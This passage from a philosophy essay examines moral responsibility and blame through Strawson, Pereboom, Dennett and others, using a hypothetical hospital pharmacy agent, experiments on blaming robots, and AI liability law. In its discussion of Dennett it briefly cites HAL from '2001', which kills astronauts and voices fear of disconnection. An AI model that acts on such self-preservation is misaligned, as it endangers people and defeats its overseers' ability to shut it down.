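An obvious objection is that Strawson describes what people do, when the question was what it would be rational for them to do. He answers that our commitment to the reactive attitudes is part of the framework of human life. We can criticise particular feelings within the framework, such as resentment based on a misunderstanding, but we cannot review the framework as a whole. He compares this commitment to our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people can refine but did not choose and could not give up. He adds that if we *could* choose whether to have reactive attitudes, we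 should choose by asking what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not bear on that choice.

The argument is weakest at step 3. Abnormality can't be universal if "abnormal" means "unusual", but a man with delusions is exempt because he lacks some capacity, not because he is unusual, and everyone could lack a capacity. Strawson concedes that his treatment of this point may look too quick, but says step 4 deals with whatever it leaves out. Step 4 doesn't seem to address Pereboom's example of Professor Plum, though. Plum knows what he is doing and can take part in ordinary relationships, yet many people want to excuse him when they hear about the neuroscientists. If they are right, there may be a reason to withhold blame that belongs in neither of Strawson's groups, and Pereboom thinks it applies to everyone in a deterministic world.

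Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Strawson's argument. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common interpretations. On one, he is claiming that we are psychologically unable to give up the reactive attitudes. On the other, he is making a conceptual point, that we can't use the notions that make up a practice to defend or attack the whole practice. Hieronymi thinks neither interpretation prepares readers for what they will find in the text.

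The psychological claim, at least, would not answer most sceptics. People may be unable to stop fearing spiders, but this doesn't show that spiders are dangerous. Sceptics such as Pereboom also ask people to give up much less than Strawson says they cannot give up. They want people to stop believing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which would not require the patient to treat Omar as an object for the rest of his life.

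Strawson has still shown that most of what we do when we hold each other responsible depends on distinctions we can draw without any view about determinism. The patient, for example, can tell the difference between Omar ignoring the warning and never receiving it, and between Omar and a small child.

### Resenting a machine

Even if Strawson's psychological claim is true of how people treat each other, it does not extend to machines. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy agent, and not Omar, had ignored the supplier's warning. The engineers would look through its memory to find out why, and nobody would think this was beyond human capacity. Strawson thought that we would be terribly isolated if we took the objective attitude toward everyone. People sometimes get angry at machines, but they would not be isolated if they stopped.

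Strawson's account may still help us decide when resentment toward a machine would make sense. If resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, the patient needs to know whether the agent's mistake showed either. If the agent represented only boxes, dates and prices, and had no idea that a shortage would hurt someone, it had no attitude toward her that she could resent. A machine that understood she would be in pain, and ordered bandages anyway because her pain did not matter to it, would be a much harder case. Strawson describes human relationships, but he doesn't say that only something with a human brain could take part in one.

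This offers Tollon a way to remove the metaphysical baggage he complained about. We could ask whether an AI system can take part in relationships where resentment and gratitude make sense, without asking whether it has free will. The answer would not always be obvious. A man who talks to a companion program every evening may be grateful to it and hurt when it fails to mention his birthday, while its maker sees only a product. His feelings show that he has taken the participant attitude, but they do not show that the program has any goodwill toward him.

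### Dennett's club

Dennett defends something closer to the optimists' position. According to Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of his book with Caruso, he thinks of responsible people as members of a "Moral Agents Club". Normal people can control themselves and stop others from turning them into puppets, which he regards as the only kind of free will worth wanting. Bears and babies can't, so they are not members. Members who break the rules go to prison mainly because others need to see that this has consequences. Dennett agrees with Caruso that retribution is not justice, but he doesn't think this rules out punishment, praise or blame.

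A sceptic could join this club without accepting desert. *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* describes how Dennett's side uses a comparison with games to argue that it is fair to treat nearly everyone as a moral agent, while Waller uses the same comparison to argue that desert is unfair. A runner with weak lungs, for instance, might accept the rules of a race, and even think races are good, without thinking that he deserves to come last.

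Dennett also considered what a machine would need to be responsible, in a 1990s essay about HAL, the computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The republished version, *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), starts from the law's requirement of a guilty mind. The law requires a purpose, a belief or negligence, but it does not require the murderer to feel anything, since a cold-blooded killer is no less guilty than an angry one. Dennett thinks that many existing programs have simple purposes and beliefs.

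His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He thinks Deep Blue deserves the credit for that game more than its designers do, just as Kasparov, not his teachers, deserves the credit for winning the match. But Deep Blue could not be guilty of anything, because it played only chess and could not even think of cheating.

Dennett says a morally responsible machine would need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. It would have to notice and criticise its own bad habits of thought, which would make it teachable. It would also need to know something about human life. He requires only a modest amount of this knowledge, since we do not excuse sexist men because they can't imagine what it is like to be a woman. The machine could pick up the knowledge in a kind of childhood,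 but programmers could in theory write the whole childhood by hand. Dennett thinks such a machine would have the same moral standing as a real person with the same abilities, so he would reject the argument from design.

Machines that meet these conditions may be able to take part in our responsibility practices, but we might not gain anything by including them. A threat of prison deters people because they want to stay out of prison. HAL says it is afraid when an astronaut disconnects it, but the pharmacy agent may not care whether anyone switches it off. Engineers could perhaps build an agent that cared and then threaten it whenever it ignored an email, but building one that reads its email would be simpler and probably kinder.

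### Blame that builds sensitivity to reasons

Strawson accused the optimists of a "one-eyed utilitarianism" because they treated blame as a device for controlling people and forgot that it expresses how people feel. Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas try to account for both roles of blame. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as partly a consequentialist, who justifies practices by their results but also emphasizes human nature and everyday practice.

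On McGeer's view, the patient who tells Omar that she resents what he did is treating him as someone who can understand why it was wrong. He might defend himself, apologise, or think about her for the first time. People stay sensitive to moral reasons partly because others react when they ignore those reasons. Vargas argues in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that praise and blame are justified because, over time, they help us become better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

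Vargas applies this justification to the practice as a whole, not to each act of blame. The patient need not work out whether her resentment will improve Omar, just as a referee need not work out whether each penalty will improve football. Omar could be to blame even if he were about to die and had no time to improve.

None of this requires determinism to be false, because people can learn from criticism in a deterministic world. But the account does require blame to have the effects McGeer and Vargas hope for, and Gogoshin's evidence about drug users and factory workers suggests that blame sometimes has the opposite effect. Sceptics could also accept the whole account but deny that it has anything to do with basic desert.

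For blame to work on a machine in this way, the machine would have to do at least three things:

1. Take in criticism. It would have to recognise that someone is accusing it of doing wrong, and understand what it did and whom it hurt.
2. Answer for itself. It would have to give the reasons on which it actually acted, and say whether it still thinks they were good ones.
3. Change. It would have to treat similar cases differently in future because it accepted the criticism.

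The hospital could test its pharmacy agent for all of these. Suppose a nurse tells the agent that its mistake left a woman in pain for two days, and it apologises and saves a note in its memory. The engineers could send it a warning about a different drug, in different words, and see whether it now orders in time. They could also send it a complaint that wrongly blames it for a delay caused by a broken lift. If it apologises just as warmly for the lift and starts ordering more sedatives, it is responding to the tone of the complaint and not to the reasons in it. If it ignores the warning and gives a reason, the engineers could check that reason by editing the supplier's email, as in the test for causal control.

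The engineers could also retrain the agent until it stopped making the mistake. But this would change the agent without persuading it of anything, like giving Omar a drug that made him enjoy reading email. The hospital might not care how the agent improved, and that would be a good reason not to bother with blame.

Even an agent that passed every test might need only criticism, not resentment. People can learn something from resentment that they wouldn't learn from a calm report, because they care what others feel about them. If the agent doesn't care, it will learn nothing from the patient's anger that the engineers couldn't explain in a report. McGeer's and Vargas's arguments would then give us a reason to explain the agent's mistakes to it, but not to be angry with it.

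### Asking how far to let machines in

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about the conditions for moral agency has little practical use, so they recommend asking instead how far machines *should* take part in practices in which people normally assume moral agency. They call this a normative approach, and think people could follow it without using the term "moral agent".

The hospital, for example, might ask whether nurses should complain directly to the pharmacy agent, whether the agent should explain its orders at the weekly staff meeting, and whether a report on the shortage should list the agent among those at fault. Behdadi and Munthe think the answers should depend on how valuable the machine's work is, how much harm it could do, and how sharing responsibility with it would affect society.

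Behdadi and Munthe describe several ways of including machines in responsibility practices. Nyholm suggests that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. Sullins compares robots to dogs bred and trained for a job, so we might give a robot responsibility that suits its training. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, who gradually get more responsibility as they grow. They recognise that this could be dangerous, since a machine may be useful only if it has more independence than is safe, particularly in war.

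Two earlier proposals are similar. Bernd Carsten Stahl argues that we could ascribe "quasi-responsibility" to computers. He thinks people ascribe responsibility for social purposes, so we could ascribe a limited form of it to a computer whenever this serves those purposes, whether or not the computer is an agent. Mark Coeckelbergh proposes "virtual" responsibility, which depends on how a machine appears to us, just as we judge other people by how they seem and behave. Behdadi and Munthe report that he has also suggested giving machines artificial versions of guilt, remorse and pride, which could help them keep learning how to behave.

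Both proposals avoid the free will dispute, but each has a problem. Whether quasi-responsibility serves Stahl's purposes depends on who ascribes it. If the hospital calls its agent quasi-responsible, investigators may look more carefully at what the agent did, or managers may use the label to avoid answering for themselves. Coeckelbergh's proposal relies on appearances, which are easy to produce. The agent's maker could give it a sad voice and a habit of apologising without changing how it orders drugs. Appearances may be good evidence about people, since few can fake remorse for years, but they are much weaker evidence about a product that a company designed to appeal to its customers.

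Behdadi and Munthe think that when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, we should err on the side of treating it as one. This is sensible if the danger is that we will mistreat a machine. It is less obviously cautious when we are deciding whom to blame, because treating a machine as a moral agent when it can't answer for its actions may let the people behind it escape blame.

### A three-year-old and a program

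Behdadi and Munthe point out that their own approach faces what they call the demarcation problem. A criterion that keeps machines out of our practices may also keep out some humans who should be included, and one that includes every human we want to include may let in machines that should be excluded. Philosophers have long had the same problem with criteria meant to separate humans from animals.

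Suppose Mia, who is three, visits her father at the pharmacy, unplugs the refrigerator and ruins a batch of vaccine. A week later, the pharmacy agent ruins another batch by having it delivered on a public holiday, when there is nobody to put it away. The agent can explain the rules for storing vaccines better than most of the staff can. It has passed the tests with the complaints, but it doesn't seem to mind what anyone thinks of it. The hospital might consider these criteria for holding someone responsible:

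| Criterion | Omar | Mia | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can state the relevant rules and apply them in clear cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Behaves differently after justified criticism | Yes, usually | Sometimes | Yes |
| Minds what other people feel about it | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Is human | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent meets the criteria about rules and criticism, and Mia does worse than the agent on both. If the hospital requires members of the practice to care what others feel, it can exclude the agent, but Mia then qualifies, although nobody thinks she is fully responsible for the vaccine. This criterion would also exclude a man who doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, and we don't normally excuse such people. The last criterion is easy to apply, but it doesn't explain why being human should matter.

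Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how serious the problem is. It seems less serious for very young children than it first appears. We already exempt Mia from blame, and she loses nothing by it. Excluding her from moral agency would be terrible if only moral agents had moral claims on us, but we can reject that idea and say that Mia's pain matters just as much as Omar's. The hospital could then require the first three abilities and accept that neither Mia nor the agent has all of them.

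The problem is more serious for some adults with intellectual disabilities. Many of them keep promises, apologise when they hurt someone and expect others to do the same. If we made the criteria stricter to exclude a clever program, we might exclude some of these people too. Unlike Mia, they would then lose some of the respect other people show them, because part of that respect is taking what they do seriously.

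Mia also differs from the agent in a way the table leaves out. Strawson says that parents cannot take either a purely objective or a purely participant attitude toward a young child. They treat her partly as if she were responsible, and gradually come to treat her as someone who really is. To help Mia become someone who thinks about other people, her father might tell her that he is cross about the refrigerator. The hospital has a similar reason to scold the agent only if scolding would help the agent become responsible and the hospital wants a responsible agent. It may prefer to replace the agent next year. So we could have good reasons to treat Mia and the agent differently even if we could not find an ability that she already has and the agent lacks.

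This is the kind of reason that Behdadi and Munthe ask for, and it doesn't mention free will. Other decisions about the agent will involve the contested notions again. The staff need to know whether the agent responds to reasons before they invite it to explain its orders, and many compatibilists consider this ability a condition of responsibility. They may also ask whether the decision was the agent's own or its designers' before they list it among those at fault, which again raises the question of sourcehood.

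Behdadi and Munthe expect this. They accept that people may still use the old criteria, as long as those people ask what a particular practice should require rather than what moral agency really is. This does make the notions easier to handle, because different practices can require different things. An agent that explains its orders clearly would be useful at the meeting even if its designers were the source of everything it did.

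But whether to punish people because they deserve it cannot be settled in the same way. The hospital could know how valuable Omar's work is, how much harm he might do, and how punishing him would affect everyone else, and still not know whether he deserves to suffer. If it punishes him only when doing so will do some good, it is no longer considering what he deserves. Behdadi and Munthe similarly acknowledge that someone who wants to allocate responsibility by its social value needs an argument for rejecting theories of desert. The free will dispute includes arguments on both sides of that issue, so a normative approach can postpone the dispute about desert but not avoid it.

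### Living without desert

Sceptics think we would be better off giving up that practice and keeping the others. *What's Desert Got to Do with It* (2025) argues that free will and basic desert play little or no role in how we hold people responsible, and that we can justify these practices without them. On this view, someone who stops believing in free will can go on holding people responsible much as before.

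In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, however, Dennett complains that the writer Sam Harris rejects free will but has largely failed to say how we should change our institutions of punishment and reward. This is a fair complaint, though some sceptics have tried to answer that question. One contributor to the *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* thinks we should go on holding people responsible for the sake of the consequences, but that dropping desert would make our practices more humane. This seems more plausible than the claim that almost nothing would change. If a court keeps a thief in prison for five years longer than is needed to protect or reform anyone, only desert could justify the extra years.

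Strawson might find such a life cold, but Pereboom replies that we could keep most of what matters in our relationships. The patient could be hurt and disappointed by Omar's indifference, tell him so, and forgive him when he changes, without believing that he deserves to suffer. Strawson's argument does not rule this out, because the patient would still be involved with Omar and expect goodwill from him. Some people already react this way some of the time, but it is much less clear whether most people could do so after a serious crime.

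Saul Smilansky agrees with the sceptics that nobody has libertarian free will, but he thinks it is fortunate that most people believe they have it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he argues that this illusion supports much of what is good in moral life. If people thought that nobody ever really deserved punishment, they might be less horrified when the innocent suffered it. And Omar might look back at the shortage and tell himself that, given his genes and upbringing, he could never have done anything else. Smilansky recommends being careful about taking the illusion away, but he doesn't recommend spreading it, because most people already have it.

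Smilansky's fears are reasonable, but they are predictions about how people would behave, and he supports them mainly with philosophical argument. A sceptic can also object that the illusion harms other people. If he is right about free will, some prisoners are suffering because the public mistakenly believes they deserve it. Pereboom could add that people have reasons to protect the innocent even if nobody deserves anything, since innocent people suffer just as much as guilty ones.

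Whether or not Smilansky is right to defend the illusion of free will in people, his argument gives us no reason to create one about machines. He wants to protect a belief that people already have and, he thinks, rely on every day. Hospital staff have long used ordering systems without believing that the systems had free will. If the maker of the pharmacy agent persuaded the patient that the agent freely chose to leave her in pain, the illusion would be new and would mostly benefit the maker.

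## How people, courts and investigators assign responsibility for what machines do

The maker of the pharmacy agent might find it fairly easy to persuade the patient that the agent was to blame. In some experiments, people have blamed imaginary robots for harm about as much as they blamed a person. Such experiments also help show what people look for when they blame anybody, and whether a view about free will plays any part. Courts provide another kind of evidence, since they have to decide who pays or goes to prison whether or not philosophers agree.

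### Souls and choices

In 2014 Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle published two experiments on whether people blame someone because they think he has a soul or because they think he can choose. According to Brown University (2014), where Malle works, 197 online volunteers in the first experiment each read about one of five characters: a normal human, a man whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The character broke seven rules, some more serious than others, and the volunteers rated how much blame it deserved each time. They then said whether it could choose and form intentions, and whether it had a soul.

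The volunteers generally thought that both humans had souls but that, of the two, only the normal one had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will, although most of them denied that it had a soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the man without self-control least. The best predictors of blame were whether the volunteers thought the character could choose intentionally and whether they thought it was free from other people's control.

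In the second experiment, 124 new volunteers read stories that stated which characters had a soul and which could choose. Although 68% of the volunteers said they believed in souls, whether a character had a soul contributed only 7% to predicting whether they thought it had free will, and nothing to predicting how much they blamed it.

Monroe concluded that "Neuroscience is no threat at all to this concept of choice." This is a stronger claim than the results support. They are evidence against the view that ordinary people blame each other only because they believe in souls, but Pereboom's argument doesn't involve souls. He could accept that people blame Professor Plum because Plum chose to kill White, and still deny that Plum deserves the blame.

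"Choice" is also ambiguous. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* describes research by Shepard and O'Grady, who found that people distinguish *making* a choice from *having* one. In Frankfurt's story, Jones made a choice when he decided to shoot the mayor, but because of Black he arguably did not have one. A volunteer who says that the cyborg could choose may mean either. Libertarians mostly care about having a choice, so they need not take the experiments as evidence for compatibilism.

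### Whether belief in free will matters to blame

Smilansky predicted that people would behave worse and judge less carefully if they stopped believing in free will. In a 2008 experiment by Vohs and Schooler, people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, which seemed to support part of this prediction. A large project that repeated 100 psychology studies later failed to reproduce the result.

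Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tried again with 1,080 people online. Some participants reworded 15 deterministic statements, such as the claim that brain activity determines all behaviour, while others reworded neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth the oceans cover. Each participant then did one of three tasks. Some could steal up to a dollar from a stranger. The rest learned that one worker had stolen 80 cents from another, and either rated how much they blamed the thief or decided how much of his pay to take away.

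Reading deterministic statements about brains lowered people's stated belief in free will. On a scale from 0 to 100, their agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8, compared with 82.6 among people who read about oceans. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how much they stole, blamed or punished. In a later study, Monroe and colleagues found that blame changed a great deal when they varied how capable of choosing the wrongdoer seemed.

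The study counts against Smilansky, though not decisively. Participants still agreed at 66.8 out of 100 that they have free will, so they had not given up the belief. A few minutes of rewriting sentences may also show little about how someone would live after years of thinking that nobody deserves anything, and reactions to the theft of 80 cents may differ from reactions to murder. Still, the study supports a narrower claim that matters for the argument about practical need. When people blame a stranger, they seem to ask what that person could do, and their general opinion about free will has little effect on their answer.

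### What people make of determinism

Other researchers have asked people directly whether free will could exist if determinism were true. List cites a 2025 paper by Carstensen, Sellmaier, Taylor and Deroy as evidence that people tend to picture a free choice as a fork in the road. The four conclude in their title that dualists, who think the mind is something over and above the body, agree with physicalists that free will is incompatible with determinism. If that is right, incompatibilism does not come only from believing in souls, and compatibilists cannot simply assume that common sense supports them.

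It is hard to know what people think determinism means. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe looks at how people respond to stories about a deterministic universe. They think that nothing close to normal human agency would be possible there. When researchers ask whether the inhabitants' actions depend on their beliefs and values, respondents say no.

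Determinism allows what people think to affect what they do, and philosophers who debate determinism would call it a mistake to assume otherwise. People who deny that anyone in the story is free may be making this mistake and imagining a world where thinking makes no difference. Compatibilists would also deny that anyone is free in such a world.

Knobe does not think researchers should rewrite their stories until people stop answering this way. On the Experimental Philosophy Blog, he compares the problem to a study of attitudes to abortion in which some participants say that the fetus's soul goes to hell. Those participants may be badly wrong about what abortion is like, but their answer accurately shows what they believe. A psychologist therefore has good reason to keep such answers. They are less helpful to a philosopher who wants to know whether the ordinary idea of free will conflicts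 with determinism as philosophers define it, because the people who responded to the stories this way were not thinking about determinism in that sense.

The answers may not express a settled belief. In a comment on the post, Samuel Murray reports that a fair number of participants agree with inconsistent statements about determinism. In a paper with Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, he argues that people sometimes fail to respond to the deterministic parts of a story. If so, we can learn little from these experiments about whether ordinary people are compatibilists. That makes it even less likely that people rely on a view about determinism when they decide whom to blame.

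### Robots that feel

List's definition of free will does not mention feelings, but ordinary people seem to think they matter. Shepherd (2015), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked people to imagine machines so much like humans that only an X-ray could reveal the difference. Some participants read that the machines really feel pain and consciously deliberate, and others that they do neither. In each group, some then read that a machine called Sal stole a wallet he had found, and others that he returned it. Participants tended to call the conscious Sal free and responsible but tended not to describe the unconscious Sal this way, although both behaved identically.

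In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall try to find out why. In their first study, 324 students at Georgia State University read about humans, robots that learned from experience, or robots that were fully programmed in advance. The characters did the same things in every version, such as yelling when a car door slammed on their hand or standing in a shop deciding between two cereals. The students rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They attributed much less free will and responsibility to the robots than to the humans. The average scores for robots were near the middle of the scale, though, so the students were probably unsure.

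Whether the robots learned or came fully programmed made no detectable difference. Someone who thinks that only a programmed machine has an excuse might have expected the students to treat the learning robots more like people. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the students may have assumed that every robot does what its programmers decided, and a few sentences about learning would not easily change their minds. People may accept the argument from design so readily that they apply it to learning robots too, so the result doesn't show that they reject it.

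In the second study, 278 students took part. Some read that the robots were conscious, and others read that the robots only seemed to be. The students attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Unlike Shepherd's participants, they did not hold the conscious robots more responsible. The difference in free will disappeared once the analysis controlled for whether the students thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride. Whether they thought the robots could smell food or enjoy music did not matter.

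Nahmias and colleagues think it makes sense to link free will with feeling, because nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, and it is hard to see such a being as free. They connect this idea with Strawson's reactive attitudes. The explanation is attractive, but the students answered all the questions in one sitting, so it isn't the only possible one. Students who thought the robots could feel guilty may have inferred that they were free, or those who found the robots generally humanlike may have said yes to everything.

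*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) seems to contradict this result. In the experiment, people judged machines more as they judge humans when they thought the machines had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and act, but not when they thought the machines felt more. Both results can be right, because one is about whether a robot has free will and the other is about how people judge what it does. A patient might judge a program's action terrible because the program planned it carefully, yet not think the program acted freely.

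### Blaming robots and chatbots

Some researchers have asked people directly whether machines act freely. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, told participants in Spain about John, who sits in an autonomous car. In one version, John does not touch the steering wheel, and participants judged whether the car acted freely. In the other, he touches it, and they judged whether John acted freely. Participants were more willing to say that John acted freely than that the car did (p < 0.002).

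The result is unsurprising, and the evidence for it is very weak. Only 25 people took part, and Astobiza calls them a convenience sample but also says he selected them at random. Someone who denies that the car acted freely may mean that it has no free will, or only that it was following the route John gave it. Astobiza also writes that thinking and feeling both determine whether people perceive a mind, but the p-values he reports for them (0.104 and 0.164) would not normally count as significant.

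Larger studies suggest that opinion about machines is less uniform. The Sentience Institute surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023. It found that in 2023, one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. At least some of these people probably didn't think of machines as mere tools.

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer studied blame more directly in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Their 513 participants read about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants made fairly similar judgments in all three cases about how wrong the act was and how much blame the agent deserved. They also thought that the robot knew about the risk. When Stuart and Kneer let them say that the robot only "knew" in a manner of speaking, they mostly did not do so.

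Monroe's volunteers had blamed the robot least. The results probably differ because those volunteers thought their robot could not choose, whereas Stuart and Kneer described a robot that knew the danger and went ahead. People seem to judge robots by roughly the same tests they apply to humans, so how much they blame a robot depends on how the story describes it.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart asked 347 people about an AI system that might poison someone by using a new kind of fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more willing participants were to call it reckless and to blame it. They also seemed to blame its user less. If the maker of the hospital's agent describes it as a brilliant colleague that weighs every decision, the patient may blame the agent more and the hospital less, though neither has behaved differently.

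These studies used imaginary machines, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also asked about real ones. Its 975 participants rated 26 things, including some AI systems. They thought the AI systems had at most a moderate ability to plan and act and very little ability to feel, yet they rated a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. That is not a high rating, since most of us don't hold chimpanzees responsible for much, but it is higher than anyone would give an ordinary appliance.

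We can't tell from this exactly how people would assign blame for harm caused by a language-model agent that works for hours, uses a company's accounts and then explains itself in fluent English. Its explanation could easily make people think it knew more about the harm than it did. If Kneer and Stuart are right, people would then blame the agent more and its owner less.

### What ordinary judgements can show

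Even if most people blamed the software in the hospital pump, the software might not be to blame. How much their judgements count depends on one's theory of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon suggest that someone who thinks our practices determine who is responsible could use these judgements to discover the rules for applying the concept of responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on an agent's capacities would want to clarify the concept first, and could then treat the judgements as at best a clue to those capacities.

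Even on the view that practices come first, the data need careful interpretation, because people who blame the clever fertiliser system more and its user less may be following a rule of their practice or making a mistake that they would correct if someone pointed it out. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could tell participants that the user knew about the poison and could have switched the system off, and see whether they still excused him. If they changed their minds, we would have reason to think that the machine's apparent intelligence had distracted them.

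A sceptic about basic desert can accept the results of all these experiments, since they don't test whether anyone deserves blame. But they support the claim that ordinary blame depends on features we can look for without settling the free will dispute, such as whether the agent knew of the danger, could choose, and was free from other people's control. Some of these features also matter in criminal law.

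### Morse on the criminal law

The legal scholar Stephen Morse has argued for many years that free will is irrelevant to the criminal law. In *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology* (2007), he even urges expert witnesses to stop using the term. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To convict someone of a serious crime, a court normally needs a prohibited act and a guilty mental state, such as intention or recklessness, and it must reject any defence he has.
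2. The law excuses people mainly because they lack the capacity to be guided by reasons, or because someone forced them to act.
3. None of these criteria mentions free will, and none requires that determinism be false.
4. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it cannot explain why courts excuse some defendants and convict others.
5. So courts can decide who is criminally responsible without deciding whether anyone has free will.

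A court may excuse a woman who attacks her neighbour under the delusion that he is about to kill her, because her illness made her unable to understand what was going on. The court would not excuse her merely because her attack had causes, since an attack by a man who wants his neighbour's parking space has causes too. Morse calls it a fundamental error to think that finding a cause for someone's behaviour, in his brain or anywhere else, is enough to excuse him.

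This is close to Strawson's argument about resentment, and it seems right about how courts reach a verdict. Some legal writers put it differently. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, for example, says that a person is responsible because we presume that he can act according to his own free will and could have acted otherwise. But it offers this as a compatibilist account, and the presumption has little effect on a trial, since the prosecution doesn't present evidence from physics that the defendant's actions were undetermined.

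Morse also denies that the law's rules rest on free will, but this claim is weaker. Levy, in *Let's Not Do Responsibility Skepticism*, argues that most American jurisdictions have an insanity defence because of a belief that criminal responsibility requires moral responsibility, which insanity removes. If nobody is morally responsible, every defendant has as good an excuse as the people the law now excuses, including insane people, children and people acting under duress. Levy concludes that a sceptic must accept a "universal nonresponsibility" excuse.

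Levy thinks this is a reason not to put scepticism into practice, even if it is true. He thinks a state that no longer cared about guilt would care only about danger. At present, the police are not supposed to arrest a man because he is hostile, drinks too much and has criminal friends. But if a past crime matters only as evidence that he may commit another, then his drinking and his friends are evidence too, and Levy sees no good reason such a state wouldn't lock him up for them. Elizabeth Shaw, whom he discusses, replies that even sceptics should require a criminal act before anyone is detained, partly because people have a right to know in advance what is forbidden. Caruso adds that the state should interfere with people as little as it can. Levy accepts some of these reasons but doubts they would restrain a frightened public.

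He may be right about the public, but he exaggerates how much the law's distinctions depend on desert. He imagines that Alan kills his wife on purpose and Billy kills his through carelessness, and claims that a sceptical system would have to treat the two killings alike. But a sceptic still has forward-looking reasons to care about what each man intended. Alan is probably more dangerous than Billy, and the threat of prison is more likely to deter someone who is planning a murder than someone who isn't paying attention.

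So Morse is right that a jury can convict Alan without a theory of free will, but such a theory may still matter to whether his sentence is just. A legislature that sets long sentences because murderers deserve them has taken a side in the free will dispute, even if its statute never mentions it.

### A program in the dock

Morse's criteria could in principle apply to a machine. If the pharmacy agent left a patient without sedatives, a court could ask whether the agent knew about the shortage and could be guided by reasons. The tests in which engineers edit the supplier's email would be useful evidence. But a program is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge one. Even if they could, a court that convicted the agent would have to find a punishment that mattered to it.

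Some criteria for responsibility would be too easy for a machine to satisfy. According to *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, responsibility requires both the criminal act and subjective agency, meaning that the person senses, experiences or reports being the author of the act. A language model can report being the author of anything. A person's report is normally evidence of an experience, but a developer could train a model to claim or deny authorship.

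Levy thinks the difference between people and machines is deeper. He says he would be much prouder of a job offer from a committee of scholars than from a committee of computers, because people can make judgements about him and discuss them. Writing in 2022, he added that no existing robot or computer could write an article like his, understand critical feedback and make substantial revisions. Language models now write articles and revise them in response to criticism, although people dispute how well the models understand it. Levy took these abilities as a sign of something metaphysically richer than rationality, so either the models have it too, which he would presumably deny, or the abilities are a weaker sign of it than he thought.

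### California and the autonomous defendant

Civil courts decide who should pay for harm, and when a machine is involved, they usually ask which person or company behind it is liable. In 2025 California passed a law, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has applied since January 2026.

AB 316 defines AI systems partly by their varying levels of autonomy, in the engineers' sense of the word, but stops defendants from using that autonomy as an excuse. A court can therefore agree that the pharmacy agent ordered the wrong drug without anybody telling it to, and still make the hospital pay. The judge does not have to decide whether the agent chose freely, or whether its makers were the source of what it did.

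AB 316 leaves other defences available. The hospital could still argue that the agent did not cause the patient's pain, that someone else was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The last defence is the important one for the maker of Matthias's learning lift. She cannot defend herself by blaming the lift, but she may be able to argue that she took reasonable care and could not have predicted the accident. The law removes a bad excuse without making everyone who uses AI liable for everything it does. Whether it leaves a responsibility gap depends on how courts interpret foreseeability.

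### Defects instead of faults

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes further for the cases it covers, because the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into their own law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

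The directive requires courts to take into account the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within its control. This greatly weakens the excuse that Matthias gives the maker of his lift.

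The family of the woman with brain damage could use the directive against the maker of a pump sold in Europe. They would not have to prove that a programmer was careless, and if the software was too complicated for them to prove the defect, a court could in some circumstances presume it. The executive who missed his meeting could not use the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

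The directive avoids the notion of agency almost completely. It treats the pump as something that may be unsafe but does no wrong, like a lift cable that stretches too far. It doesn't say that the manufacturer deserves blame either. A company that took every precaution may still have to pay, because it earned money from the product and can insure against the risk, while the patient could do neither. Levy is right to worry about criminal laws that ignore a person's state of mind, because they might send innocent people to prison, but ignoring it is much easier to accept when a company only has to pay compensation.

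### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with the harm robots might do, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

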